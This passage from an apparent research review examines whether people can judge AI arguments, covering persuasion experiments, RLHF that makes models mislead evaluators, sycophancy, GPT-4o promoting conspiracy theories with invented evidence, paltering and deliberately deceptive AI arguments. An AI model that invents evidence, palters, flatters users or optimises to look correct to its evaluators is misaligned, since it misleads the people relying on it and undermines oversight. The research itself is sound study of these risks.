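The most direct evidence that listeners fail to spot inaccurate claims comes from their ratings afterwards. Listeners were barely more likely to think a persuader had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated with feeling that they had learned a lot just as strongly as accurate claims were. If listeners also rejected both kinds of claim equally often, their scrutiny did not separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

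There is some evidence against the explanation that listeners simply couldn't keep up with the AI's claims. Attitudes that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so under this explanation one might expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its original effect. Both remaining effects are small and imprecise, so this is a weak objection, but listeners may have thought about the AI's claims more carefully than this explanation implies.

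### Did anyone try to check?

Both sets of experiments measured changes in belief, which don't show whether a person who changed her mind after 37 claims scrutinised them as well as she could or not at all. Participants had little reason to scrutinise the claims, because they were paid survey participants talking to a stranger about a policy and earned nothing extra for being right. In the 2026 experiments, the conversation also ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes. Anyone who wanted to look something up therefore had to be quick, whereas a patient choosing a treatment could take a week to decide.

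The accuracy ratings also cover individual claims, not whole arguments. A reply can contain only true statements and still support its conclusion badly because it omits an important fact. And most of the positions were matters of political judgement, so a shift towards one of them was not in itself a mistake. The experiments therefore can't show how often people ended up with a false belief. Measuring that requires questions with known answers and a comparison of AI arguments for true answers with AI arguments for false ones.

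### Training on human approval

Researchers told the AI in these experiments to persuade, but ordinary training could have a similar effect without that instruction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Developers want correct answers, but the ratings measure which answers look correct to a person with limited time. Where the two differ, training favours the answers that look correct.

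*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can check a model's work on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

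After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models were correct barely more often. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one based on general human preferences. For incorrect programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

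Wen and colleagues also measured effort, which the persuasion experiments did not. Both groups were wrong more often even though they tried at least as hard. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading result now looks much less general than it did. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in roughly 87% of cases. The reward model was given no part of the passage. Training could hardly reward correct answers, so the main thing the model could learn was to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from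 49% to 72%.

They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators. When they used the shortened passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not be the only reason for the original result. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut off. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the effect on programs.

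Wen's team replied there that they withheld the passage deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long sources either. This is a weak defence of the claim that standard RLHF misleads people, since the original paper didn't mention the choice and developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. But withholding the passage makes the experiment more relevant to uncheckable arguments. Together, the two results suggest that training on approval can improve accuracy when the judge can see the evidence, and may teach a model to be convincing when the judge can't.

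Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, is further evidence that approval can conflict with truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who told the model that he felt like a god and a prophet, and got an admiring reply.

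Sycophancy shows that approval is a flawed target, but it mostly confirms what people already believe. For arguments that change people's minds, the closest later evidence is the reward model in the *Science* experiments. It learned from real changes of belief, and the replies it chose were more persuasive to real listeners but slightly less accurate. It selected for persuasion rather than approval, but both methods depend on the listener's reaction to tell good arguments from bad. Patients rating sixty-step arguments about their treatment would be in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage.

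## Are AI arguments for true answers more convincing than those for false ones?

AI arguments for true answers are not much more convincing than those for false ones, and in some experiments they are no more convincing at all. When researchers allowed an AI system to lie, it shifted people's beliefs about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, it was clearly more persuasive for true conclusions, but about half of that advantage came from conversations in which the AI did not really argue for the false side.

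Researchers have tested this with conspiracy theories and quiz questions, where, unlike in most political disputes, they can usually say which conclusion is true.

### The truth advantage

The truth advantage is *T* − *F*, where *T* is the average distance people move towards the AI's answer when the answer is true, and *F* is the average distance when it is false. If an AI moves people an average of 12 points towards true answers and 4 points towards false ones on a 100-point scale, the truth advantage is 8 points.

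People who can tell good arguments from bad should change their views more in response to good ones. Arguments for true answers should also be better on the whole, because the persuader can use real evidence and has no flaw to hide. So if listeners' reasoning filters arguments by soundness, *T* should be larger than *F*. A difference near zero suggests that it doesn't, as when a listener rejects sound and unsound arguments equally often.

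The measure depends on the AI as well as the listener. A positive value could mean that people noticed the weaknesses in arguments for false answers, or that the AI didn't make the strongest case it could for those answers. The experiments on conspiracy theories contain a clear example of each.

### GPT-4o for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, which excluded committed believers and sceptics. They then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). Participants could send up to ten messages before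 rating their confidence again.

An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so it is reasonable to treat debunking as arguing for the true answer and bunking as arguing for the false one.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed in the first study and the standard version in the second. The instructions in both studies allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. In the third study, the researchers told the standard version to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued for.

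| Study | Model | People | *T* (debunking) | *F* (bunking) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 12.1 | 13.7 | −1.6 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 818 | 11.2 | 4.8 | +6.4 |

The first two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −4.0 to 1.0 points in the first study and from −1.7 to 3.6 in the second. So the true gap could be a few points either way, but a truth advantage as large as the persuasive effects is very unlikely. A revised version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), changes some averages by a few tenths of a point, but no gap by more than about 0.1.

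None of the studies had a control group that talked about something else. This could bias the truth advantage more than either effect alone. If people's confidence in a conspiracy theory tended to fall by one point whatever they talked about, this would add a point to *T* and take a point from *F*, creating a spurious truth advantage of two points. The problem is probably small, because earlier experiments of the same kind found almost no change in control groups, but it is another reason to be cautious about gaps of one or two points.

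### More false claims, but stronger arguments

The fact-checks make it hard to believe that the gaps were small because the arguments on the two sides were equally good. Costello and colleagues had an AI system with live web search score the accuracy of every substantive claim the model made. In the second study, 22.8% of the claims in favour of conspiracies were clearly false, compared with 4.5% of the claims against them. Each conversation contained about 12.6 substantive claims, so those arguing for a conspiracy included nearly three clearly false claims on average, and those arguing against one included about 0.6.

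In the first study, participants rated the bunking arguments as stronger than the debunking ones, with averages of 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5. They also said they learned more new information from the bunking AI (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative, but they rated the two as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose in both groups, but by more after bunking (0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). The second study produced similar ratings of argument strength and novelty.

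Some of this may have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Participants had all chosen a theory they found at least somewhat plausible, so the debunking AI had to challenge them while the bunking AI could agree with their suspicions. They had probably also heard the standard case against the theory, which would make the debunking material less new to them. But whatever the reason, listeners who judged the soundness of the arguments by their impressions would have been misled here.

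### The same average from different changes

Arguing for the truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while bunking moved 7% that far. Bunking was more likely to produce small changes. It seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost completely.

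If the two groups had been the same size, about 70% of the people who moved by 40 points or more (16 out of every 23) would have moved towards the truth. Very large changes of mind were therefore some indication of which side was right, which suggests that at least some people were responding to the quality of the evidence. However, Costello and colleagues found this difference by looking at the distribution afterwards, not by testing a prediction. People who change their minds this much can also take little reassurance from it, because nearly a third of such changes would still have been in the wrong direction.

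A single conversation could change a person's confidence in a conspiracy theory a great deal. One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the standard GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

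Everyone in the bunking groups had such a corrective conversation. In the first study, it lowered their confidence by 19.2 points on average, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered their confidence by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The false beliefs were therefore not hard to correct, at least when the correction followed immediately.

But the study's design favored the corrections. Before the second conversation, the researchers told participants that the first AI might have misled them, and checked that they had understood. No one in the debunking groups had a second conversation that argued the other way. The correction may have worked because its arguments were better, because it came last, or because the researchers had vouched for it, and we can't tell which from this design. A patient who has accepted a faulty argument about her treatment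 would get no such warning unless someone else had already found the fault.

The revised paper adds a fourth experiment, which brings the total to 3,996 people. This experiment used four newer models from different developers and again found no consistent truth advantage. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the conspiracy theories. Participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory. Debunking made the posts considerably better, while bunking had little effect on them. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately come to suspect. That would limit the spread of false beliefs without helping the people who hold them.

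### How refusals enlarge the gap

In the third study, telling GPT-4o to be accurate more than halved how much it increased belief in conspiracies, but barely changed how much it reduced that belief. The resulting truth advantage of 6.4 points is the largest in the three studies.

However, the model made a real attempt to argue for the conspiracy theory, as the researchers had asked, in only 85% of the bunking conversations, compared with 99% for arguing against it in the debunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of the bunking conversations without a real attempt and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then presented accurate information and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered confidence in the theory by 14.4 points on average, and because they count as bunking, they lower *F* sharply.

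If 15% of conversations moved people by −14.4 points and the overall average was 4.8, the other 85% must have moved them by about 8 points towards the conspiracy. Counting only those conversations reduces the gap with the debunking effect from 6.4 points to about 3.

The theories that GPT-4o refused to defend may also have been the easiest to debunk, so excluding them only from the bunking side would make the comparison unfair. Costello and colleagues therefore had the model generate an opening argument for the opposite side of each conversation, and excluded debunking conversations about theories it refused to defend. The truth advantage was then 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1).

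The 6.4 figure is better for predicting what will happen if a company tells its model to be accurate, because a refusal protects people just as well as a weak argument does. But a refusal provides no evidence about how well listeners can evaluate arguments, so 3.2 is better for measuring that.

Even the 3.2 points may be due more to the model than to its listeners. In all three studies, people probably responded to how strong the evidence looked. GPT-4o could make the false side look as strong as the true one when it was free to invent evidence. Having to be accurate left it with less evidence for the false side, so its arguments for that side persuaded people less. If so, listeners did nothing differently in the third study, and the instruction to be accurate made apparent strength a better guide to the truth. Listeners cannot see whether a model has such an instruction.

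### Misleading people with true statements

Worryingly, even accurate arguments for conspiracy theories worked. The instruction reduced clearly false claims to 5.9% when the model argued for a theory, compared with 4.0% when it argued against one, but its arguments for the theory still moved people about 8 points towards it. Among the conversations in which the model argued for a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims moved people 8.2 points. The corresponding figures for the first two studies, where the model was free to lie, were 13.4 and 9.7.

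Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that would make them look innocent, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. A listener who looked up every claim would find them all correct.

The evidence for paltering in these conversations is indirect because it rests on the accuracy scores of individual claims. A conversation can have a high average score and still contain one decisive falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of paltering, drawn from AI assistants' replies in 2,400 scenarios, many of which involved recommending a product or service. In one example, an assistant says that an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out the high risks.

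Liang and colleagues found that paltering became more frequent and more harmful to users' decisions after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that outright falsehoods also became more common. In a simulated shop, when the model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had that feature in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after. An instruction to be accurate, by contrast, may well replace lying with paltering.

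These results are limited because the models that Liang and colleagues compared before and after training were small and are now old. An AI judge also did most of the labelling, and although it usually agreed with the majority of human raters, the raters barely agreed with one another. Such disagreement is to be expected if paltering is hard to recognise, but it makes the exact rates unreliable. Together, the studies support the modest conclusion that AI systems palter, sometimes without anyone telling them to mislead.

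### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers, whereas people who discuss a conspiracy theory in a survey have little reason to get the answer right. In their first study, 888 of the 1,242 participants took the quiz, which had ten two-option questions covering trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 chatted with another participant, who earned money for persuading them.

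For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the incorrect one. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web, so they could rely only on their own knowledge and their judgment of the argument.

In a second study, other people took a quiz either alone or with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, which took part in 3,598 chats. Questions on finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasting questions. People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly in the first study and 75.3% in the second. The table compares them with people who had a persuader, and its last two columns are calculated from those results.

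| Persuader | Gain in accuracy when truthful (*T*) | Loss in accuracy when deceptive (*F*) | Truth advantage | Wrong answers corrected (net) | Right answers lost (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 | 34% | 23% |

Both AI systems lowered people's accuracy more when they deceived them than they raised it when they told the truth. That would be a negative truth advantage, which is worse than any result in the conspiracy studies. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the difference partly reflects how many answers could change in each direction. If 70 people in 100 would get a question right on their own, a truthful persuader can improve only 30 answers, while a deceptive one can spoil 70.

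The last two columns allow for it by dividing each change by the largest change possible. Claude corrected 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, but changed only 22% of those that would have been right to wrong ones. By this calculation, all three persuaders have a truth advantage of 10 to 19 percentage points.

This doesn't establish that people were good at judging arguments. Many of those who were right would have known the answer, which is enough to resist an argument against it. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject a case for Sydney without finding its flaw. People who were wrong would more often have been guessing, so they had less reason to keep their answer. The same results can therefore give a negative or a positive truth advantage, and neither version separates how well people reasoned from what they already knew.

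A third calculation is even more misleading as a measure of the truth's advantage, because it ignores how people would have answered alone. With Claude as the persuader, people gave the answer it argued for 82.4% of the time when that answer was correct and 44.9% of the time when it was incorrect, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Without persuasion, they would have given the correct answer 70.2% of the time and the incorrect one 29.8% of the time, a gap of 40.4 points.

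Liu and colleagues also found better evidence that people can learn to tell true answers from false ones. Agreement with Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points over the quiz, while agreement with its true answers did not fall significantly. After people held on to a correct answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, their agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Agreement with human persuaders fell by almost nothing in the same situation. People seem to have used the questions they could answer to judge Claude on those they could not.

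Listeners can learn this way only if they can answer some of the questions, and signals of quality that have nothing to do with truth can still sway them. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" than the human persuaders did, and in an exploratory analysis these words accounted for about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point lead over them in overall agreement. An AI can easily attach such words to a false answer.

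### Using the truth advantage to detect manipulation

A truth advantage near zero would be a useful warning, because the truth advantage measures something that Akbulut and colleagues' count of manipulative cues leaves out. But a value near zero is not a reliable sign of manipulation, for several reasons.

The truth advantage describes a group of people, not a single conversation. Imagine that half of an AI's users are specialists, who move 20 points towards true answers and not at all towards false ones, while the other half are laypeople, who move 10 points towards either. The overall truth advantage is a healthy 10 points, but the laypeople's is zero, so they have no protection. Even that zero doesn't mean that a particular layperson was misled, since she may have heard a good argument.

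Researchers also need to know the right answers, so the measure only works for questions that someone has already settled, whereas people will often want an AI's advice on unsettled ones. A truth advantage found in trivia may not carry over to a choice between two new treatments. An argument for a true answer can also be unsound. Even on the debunking side, 11.8% of the claims made by GPT-4o without its safeguards were clearly false. People who accepted those claims moved towards the truth and raised *T*, although their reasoning had failed to reject a bad argument.

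Prior beliefs can create a truth advantage or hide one, as the quiz shows. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence of a truth advantage, which it estimated at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Costello and colleagues dealt with this quite well by choosing people who were unsure. The topic is a bigger problem in their studies, because the true side nearly always denied a secret plot. If stories about plots are more gripping, this would have raised *F* and hidden a real ability to recognise good arguments. If the truth were the more exciting answer, people's preference for exciting stories would be mistaken for good judgement.

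Finally, the truth advantage can be zero even if everyone reasons perfectly. Take a listener who is 50% confident in a medical claim when an AI tells her about a trial that supports it. She thinks an AI would report such a trial 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Her confidence should then rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%.

If the AI can describe an invented trial that she can't distinguish from a real one, either description will raise her confidence by the same 17 points, so *T* and *F* are equal. The AI has not bypassed her reasoning, and she has made no mistake in weighing the information she had, but her reasoning still did not protect her.

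The measure can also fail in the other direction. An AI might terrify people into believing true warnings about their health but argue clumsily for false ones. It would then have a large truth advantage, even though it had manipulated its users on almost any account of manipulation.

A zero truth advantage is not necessarily harmful, either. If an AI moves people 12 points towards whatever it argues for, and argues for the truth nine times out of ten, it moves them 9.6 points towards the truth on average. If it argues for the truth only half the time, the average is zero. The outcome depends entirely on which side the AI takes, because the listeners don't correct for false arguments themselves.

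The truth advantage is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for judging conversations. If further training raises both *T* and *F* by five points, the new version of the model is more persuasive, but its users are no better at telling when it is wrong.

### A better experiment

Better questions would remove several of these faults. Researchers could select two-answer questions that about half of people get right alone, as Liu and colleagues recommend, so that arguments have equal room to raise or lower accuracy. They could record people's confidence beforehand and report the truth advantage separately for those who were guessing. They could also balance the topics so that the true answer is the surprising one half the time. For conspiracy theories, this would mean including plots that really happened.

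The AI should argue for each answer to every question, and participants should be randomly assigned which argument they hear. A control group should talk to the AI about something unrelated. Researchers should report refusals separately and give the truth advantage with and without them, as Costello and colleagues did, because refusals matter for a product's safety but are not evidence about its users.

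None of this separates the truth of an answer from the soundness of the argument for it. To separate them, researchers could write two arguments for the same true answer, one sound and one seriously flawed, and compare how much each persuades people. Because the answer is the same, prior knowledge of it would not explain a difference. If both arguments were equally persuasive, people would have failed to respond to the flaw. Researchers could also vary whether participants would be able to judge the flawed step if they looked at it, which would help distinguish a failure to look for flaws from a lack of knowledge. Giving some participants an hour and a search engine would show how much of the failure comes from the conditions of the experiment.

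Measuring one person's truth advantage is much harder. If someone agrees with the AI about half the time and hears five arguments for true answers and five for false ones, the standard error on the difference between the two rates is about 32 percentage points. With fifty of each, it is still 10 points. A hundred conversations would tire most people, and they might learn to distrust the AI, as Liu's quiz takers did after far fewer.

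Researchers would still be using questions with known answers. They could come closer to the patient's situation by choosing questions that specialists have settled but participants can't check, such as which statistical correction suits a particular kind of trial. They would then have to assume that people respond the same way to arguments about questions that specialists have not settled.

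## Can people tell from the inside whether they have evaluated an argument?

People can't reliably tell from the inside whether they have evaluated an argument well. Their feeling of understanding depends partly on the argument's length and vocabulary, which are poor signs of soundness. They do better when they know the subject or when an explanation makes a mistake easy to see, but they usually have neither advantage with an argument they can't check.

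This matters because asking people is the quickest way to apply the bypassing-reason test. Measuring one listener's truth advantage would take about a hundred conversations, while asking her whether she understood the reasons and found them convincing takes a minute.

### What a listener can report about her own reasoning

If a person were asked whether she had evaluated an argument, her answer would draw on felt understanding, which is the sense of having grasped an explanation, whether or not she has. If that sense is inaccurate, she can sincerely report that she weighed the argument and be wrong.

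The patient with the sixty-step argument can probably report accurately whether she engaged with it, since she knows that she read and thought about every step. She is less able to judge whether she could evaluate it, because to know whether she would have caught a wrong statistical correction, she would have to know what can be wrong with one. She is even less able to tell whether her belief tracks the quality of the argument, because that depends on what she would have believed if the argument had been different, and she has seen only one version.

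The bypassing-reason test can tolerate listeners who are generally overconfident, but not listeners who are about equally confident in sound and unsound arguments. Suppose half of an AI's arguments are sound, and listeners are on average 85% confident in the sound ones and 45% confident in the unsound ones. Their average confidence is 65%, which is 15 points too high, but subtracting 15 points from each rating would correct that, and the ratings still separate good arguments from bad. If listeners were instead 80% confident in the unsound arguments, subtracting 32.5 points would correct the average, but the ratings would still be almost useless for telling the two apart.

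### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

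In several variations of this experiment, people rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after they tried to explain it. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. A likely reason is that someone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether she can, whereas a vague idea of a mechanism can feel complete until she has to explain it.

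People may also mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works, a possibility that *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses. They can make a similar mistake with an argument. The patient may feel that she understands a correction because she knows it is meant to account for participants who dropped out of a trial, even though she doesn't know why it accounts for them properly.

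The illusion seems fairly robust. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. It is less clear why people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. In the experiments behind *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zipper works also lowered their rating of how well they understood how snow forms. If they had only discovered a gap in their knowledge of zippers, their rating for snow should have stayed the same. Trying to explain something may instead make people more modest about everything they know. If so, the lower rating isn't necessarily a more accurate measure of how well they understand any one thing.

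These experiments also mostly concern things people believe they already understand, not an argument they have just read. But there is little reason to expect a fresh explanation to remove the illusion. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding just after someone has explained something to them.

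### Fluency and jargon

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Familiar words and a clear order make a text easier to process, and this ease can feel like understanding. This is a problem with AI systems because they can argue equally fluently for true and false conclusions.

But fluency can't be the whole reason, because people sometimes prefer an explanation that is harder to follow. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,698 participants, on how technical terms affect people's opinion of scientific explanations. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. One was that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can result in visible light. In another version, "charged leptons collide" and release the light as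 electromagnetic waves.

People gave the circular explanations without jargon an average satisfaction rating of 2.81. Adding jargon raised this by 0.68 points, and replacing ordinary words with jargon raised it by 0.40. Neither change made the explanations easier to understand, and replacing words made them harder to understand. When an explanation was already complete, jargon either made no difference to satisfaction or reduced it.

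Cruz and Lombrozo think people assume that jargon fills a gap in an explanation. Laypeople could see that something was missing from a circular explanation without jargon, but they rated the gap as smaller when jargon was added, even when the researchers had invented the technical word. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but this happened for complete explanations too, so it doesn't explain why jargon made only the circular ones seem better.

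The patient's sixty steps are not circular, but she could fill gaps in the same way. If she reads that the system "adjusted for informative censoring", she may assume the phrase stands for a good reason. It often does, but her satisfaction with that step then depends on her trust that a good reason exists, even if she feels she has seen it.

The result also shows that the wording of a self-report question matters. Someone can find an explanation satisfying without finding it comprehensible, so "Were you convinced by the reasons?" and "Did you understand the reasons?" may get different answers. The second question is better for detecting an explanation that the listener can't follow, but it doesn't help detect a wrong explanation that she follows easily.

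### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how someone could exploit this weakness on purpose. People have limited time and attention and can't investigate anything to the very end, so they need a rough signal that they have thought about it enough. Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity is one such signal, and that people keep thinking while they feel confused and feel able to stop once the matter seems clear.

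If that is right, anyone who can produce the feeling of clarity can also make people stop inquiring before they find the flaw. Nguyen works out how to produce this feeling by looking at real understanding. A person who understands something can categorise its parts easily, see connections between them, come up with new explanations and communicate what she knows. A manipulator therefore offers a system of thought that makes all of this feel easy. Some conspiracy theories do so by providing a ready explanation for every event. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest teacher, because a system is easier to make neat when it doesn't have to be accurate.

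Nguyen thinks people who are misled by a feeling of clarity are using a reasonable shortcut in an environment that exploits it, rather than being lazy or gullible. The exploitation doesn't have to be intentional. He gives the example of a pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm. An AI system trained on human approval could also exploit the shortcut without anyone intending it, if people tend to approve of answers that feel clear.

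His argument depends on an empirical claim about how people decide to stop thinking, which he presents as a plausible hypothesis that would explain observations from several fields. He doesn't claim that clarity is the only signal people use. Still, the hypothesis is a serious problem for self-reports. When the patient asks herself whether she has examined the argument enough, she consults the feeling that made her stop examining it. If the argument produced that feeling too early, asking her again won't reveal this.

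The possibility of a false sense of clarity also makes the strict reading of "bypass" look less safe. A persuader who creates that sense doesn't prevent the listener from deliberating, but does influence when she stops. The listener could still truthfully say that she thought about the argument until it seemed clear.

### AI explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, because people would presumably notice bad reasons. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) later found that people who used a language model's explanations to check facts relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong.

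A later experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence directly. The researchers showed 301 Americans questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some were multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, which people without expertise answer little better than by guessing. The others were short-answer trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

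The researchers compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People's confidence matched the model's actual accuracy less closely than the model's own confidence did, and it was worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. With the ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate how often the model was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

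The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Newer models are right more often, so the same trust in them would be less misplaced on average. But the effect of length comes from how people read, so it would probably persist with newer models.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they changed the explanations to express uncertainty whenever the model's internal confidence was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The new wording conveyed useful information from the model's probabilities about its reliability, so the improvement doesn't mean that people had become better at evaluating explanations. A model that was confidently wrong, or that had learned to sound confident, would still mislead them.

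Explanations can do even more damage when an AI gives them to deceive. In a randomised trial by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, summarised in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news headlines with the help of an AI. Deceptive explanations made them believe false headlines more than they did without AI, and could be more persuasive than honest explanations. They also did more harm than incorrect labels without reasons. So the reasons made the error more convincing, although a person who could evaluate them should have found the error easier to reject.

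### What persuaded people say about the reasoning

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, asked people why they had changed their minds. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote arguments of 250 to 300 words on ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and drone registration. The researchers randomly assigned 602 participants to ten groups. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single deceptive strategy, one read arguments that combined three, and a control group read arguments that relied only on facts. Each participant read ten arguments, half of which opposed their initial view, and rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after each argument.

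When an argument opposed people's initial view, two strategies changed their minds significantly more than the factual arguments did. Inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly moved people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and leaving a claim vague and challenging the reader to disprove it did so 57.3% of the time. When the arguments supported people's initial view, the figures were 35.2% and 28.2%. Some of that difference probably comes from the 1-to-7 scale, because someone who starts at 6 can move up by only one point but down by five.

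Of the people who changed their minds, 52.8% said they did so because the AI's answer "felt like logical reasoning", the most common reason, and 34.4% said that it felt authoritative (they could give more than one reason). Yeo and colleagues did not break these figures down by group, so we can't tell whether people called deceptive arguments logical less often than factual ones. But nine of the ten groups read deceptive arguments, so most of these answers were almost certainly about arguments designed to mislead. If someone had applied the bypassing-reason test by asking these participants, they would have said that they had used their reasoning.

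Interviews with ten people suggest how this can happen even when readers are suspicious. One participant thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" to be true, but still found the situation possible without the numbers. Another strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars at first and doubted the invented emissions figures, but still ended up neutral. These readers noticed the bad evidence but kept the general story it was meant to support. That can be sensible if the story has other support. But catching an AI inventing a number is also a reason to doubt its other claims, and these readers seem to have given that little weight.

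Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but the pattern fits other researchers' findings. Participants in the experiments by Costello and colleagues rated GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and Jones, Wong and colleagues found that people's confidence can rise without their accuracy rising.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

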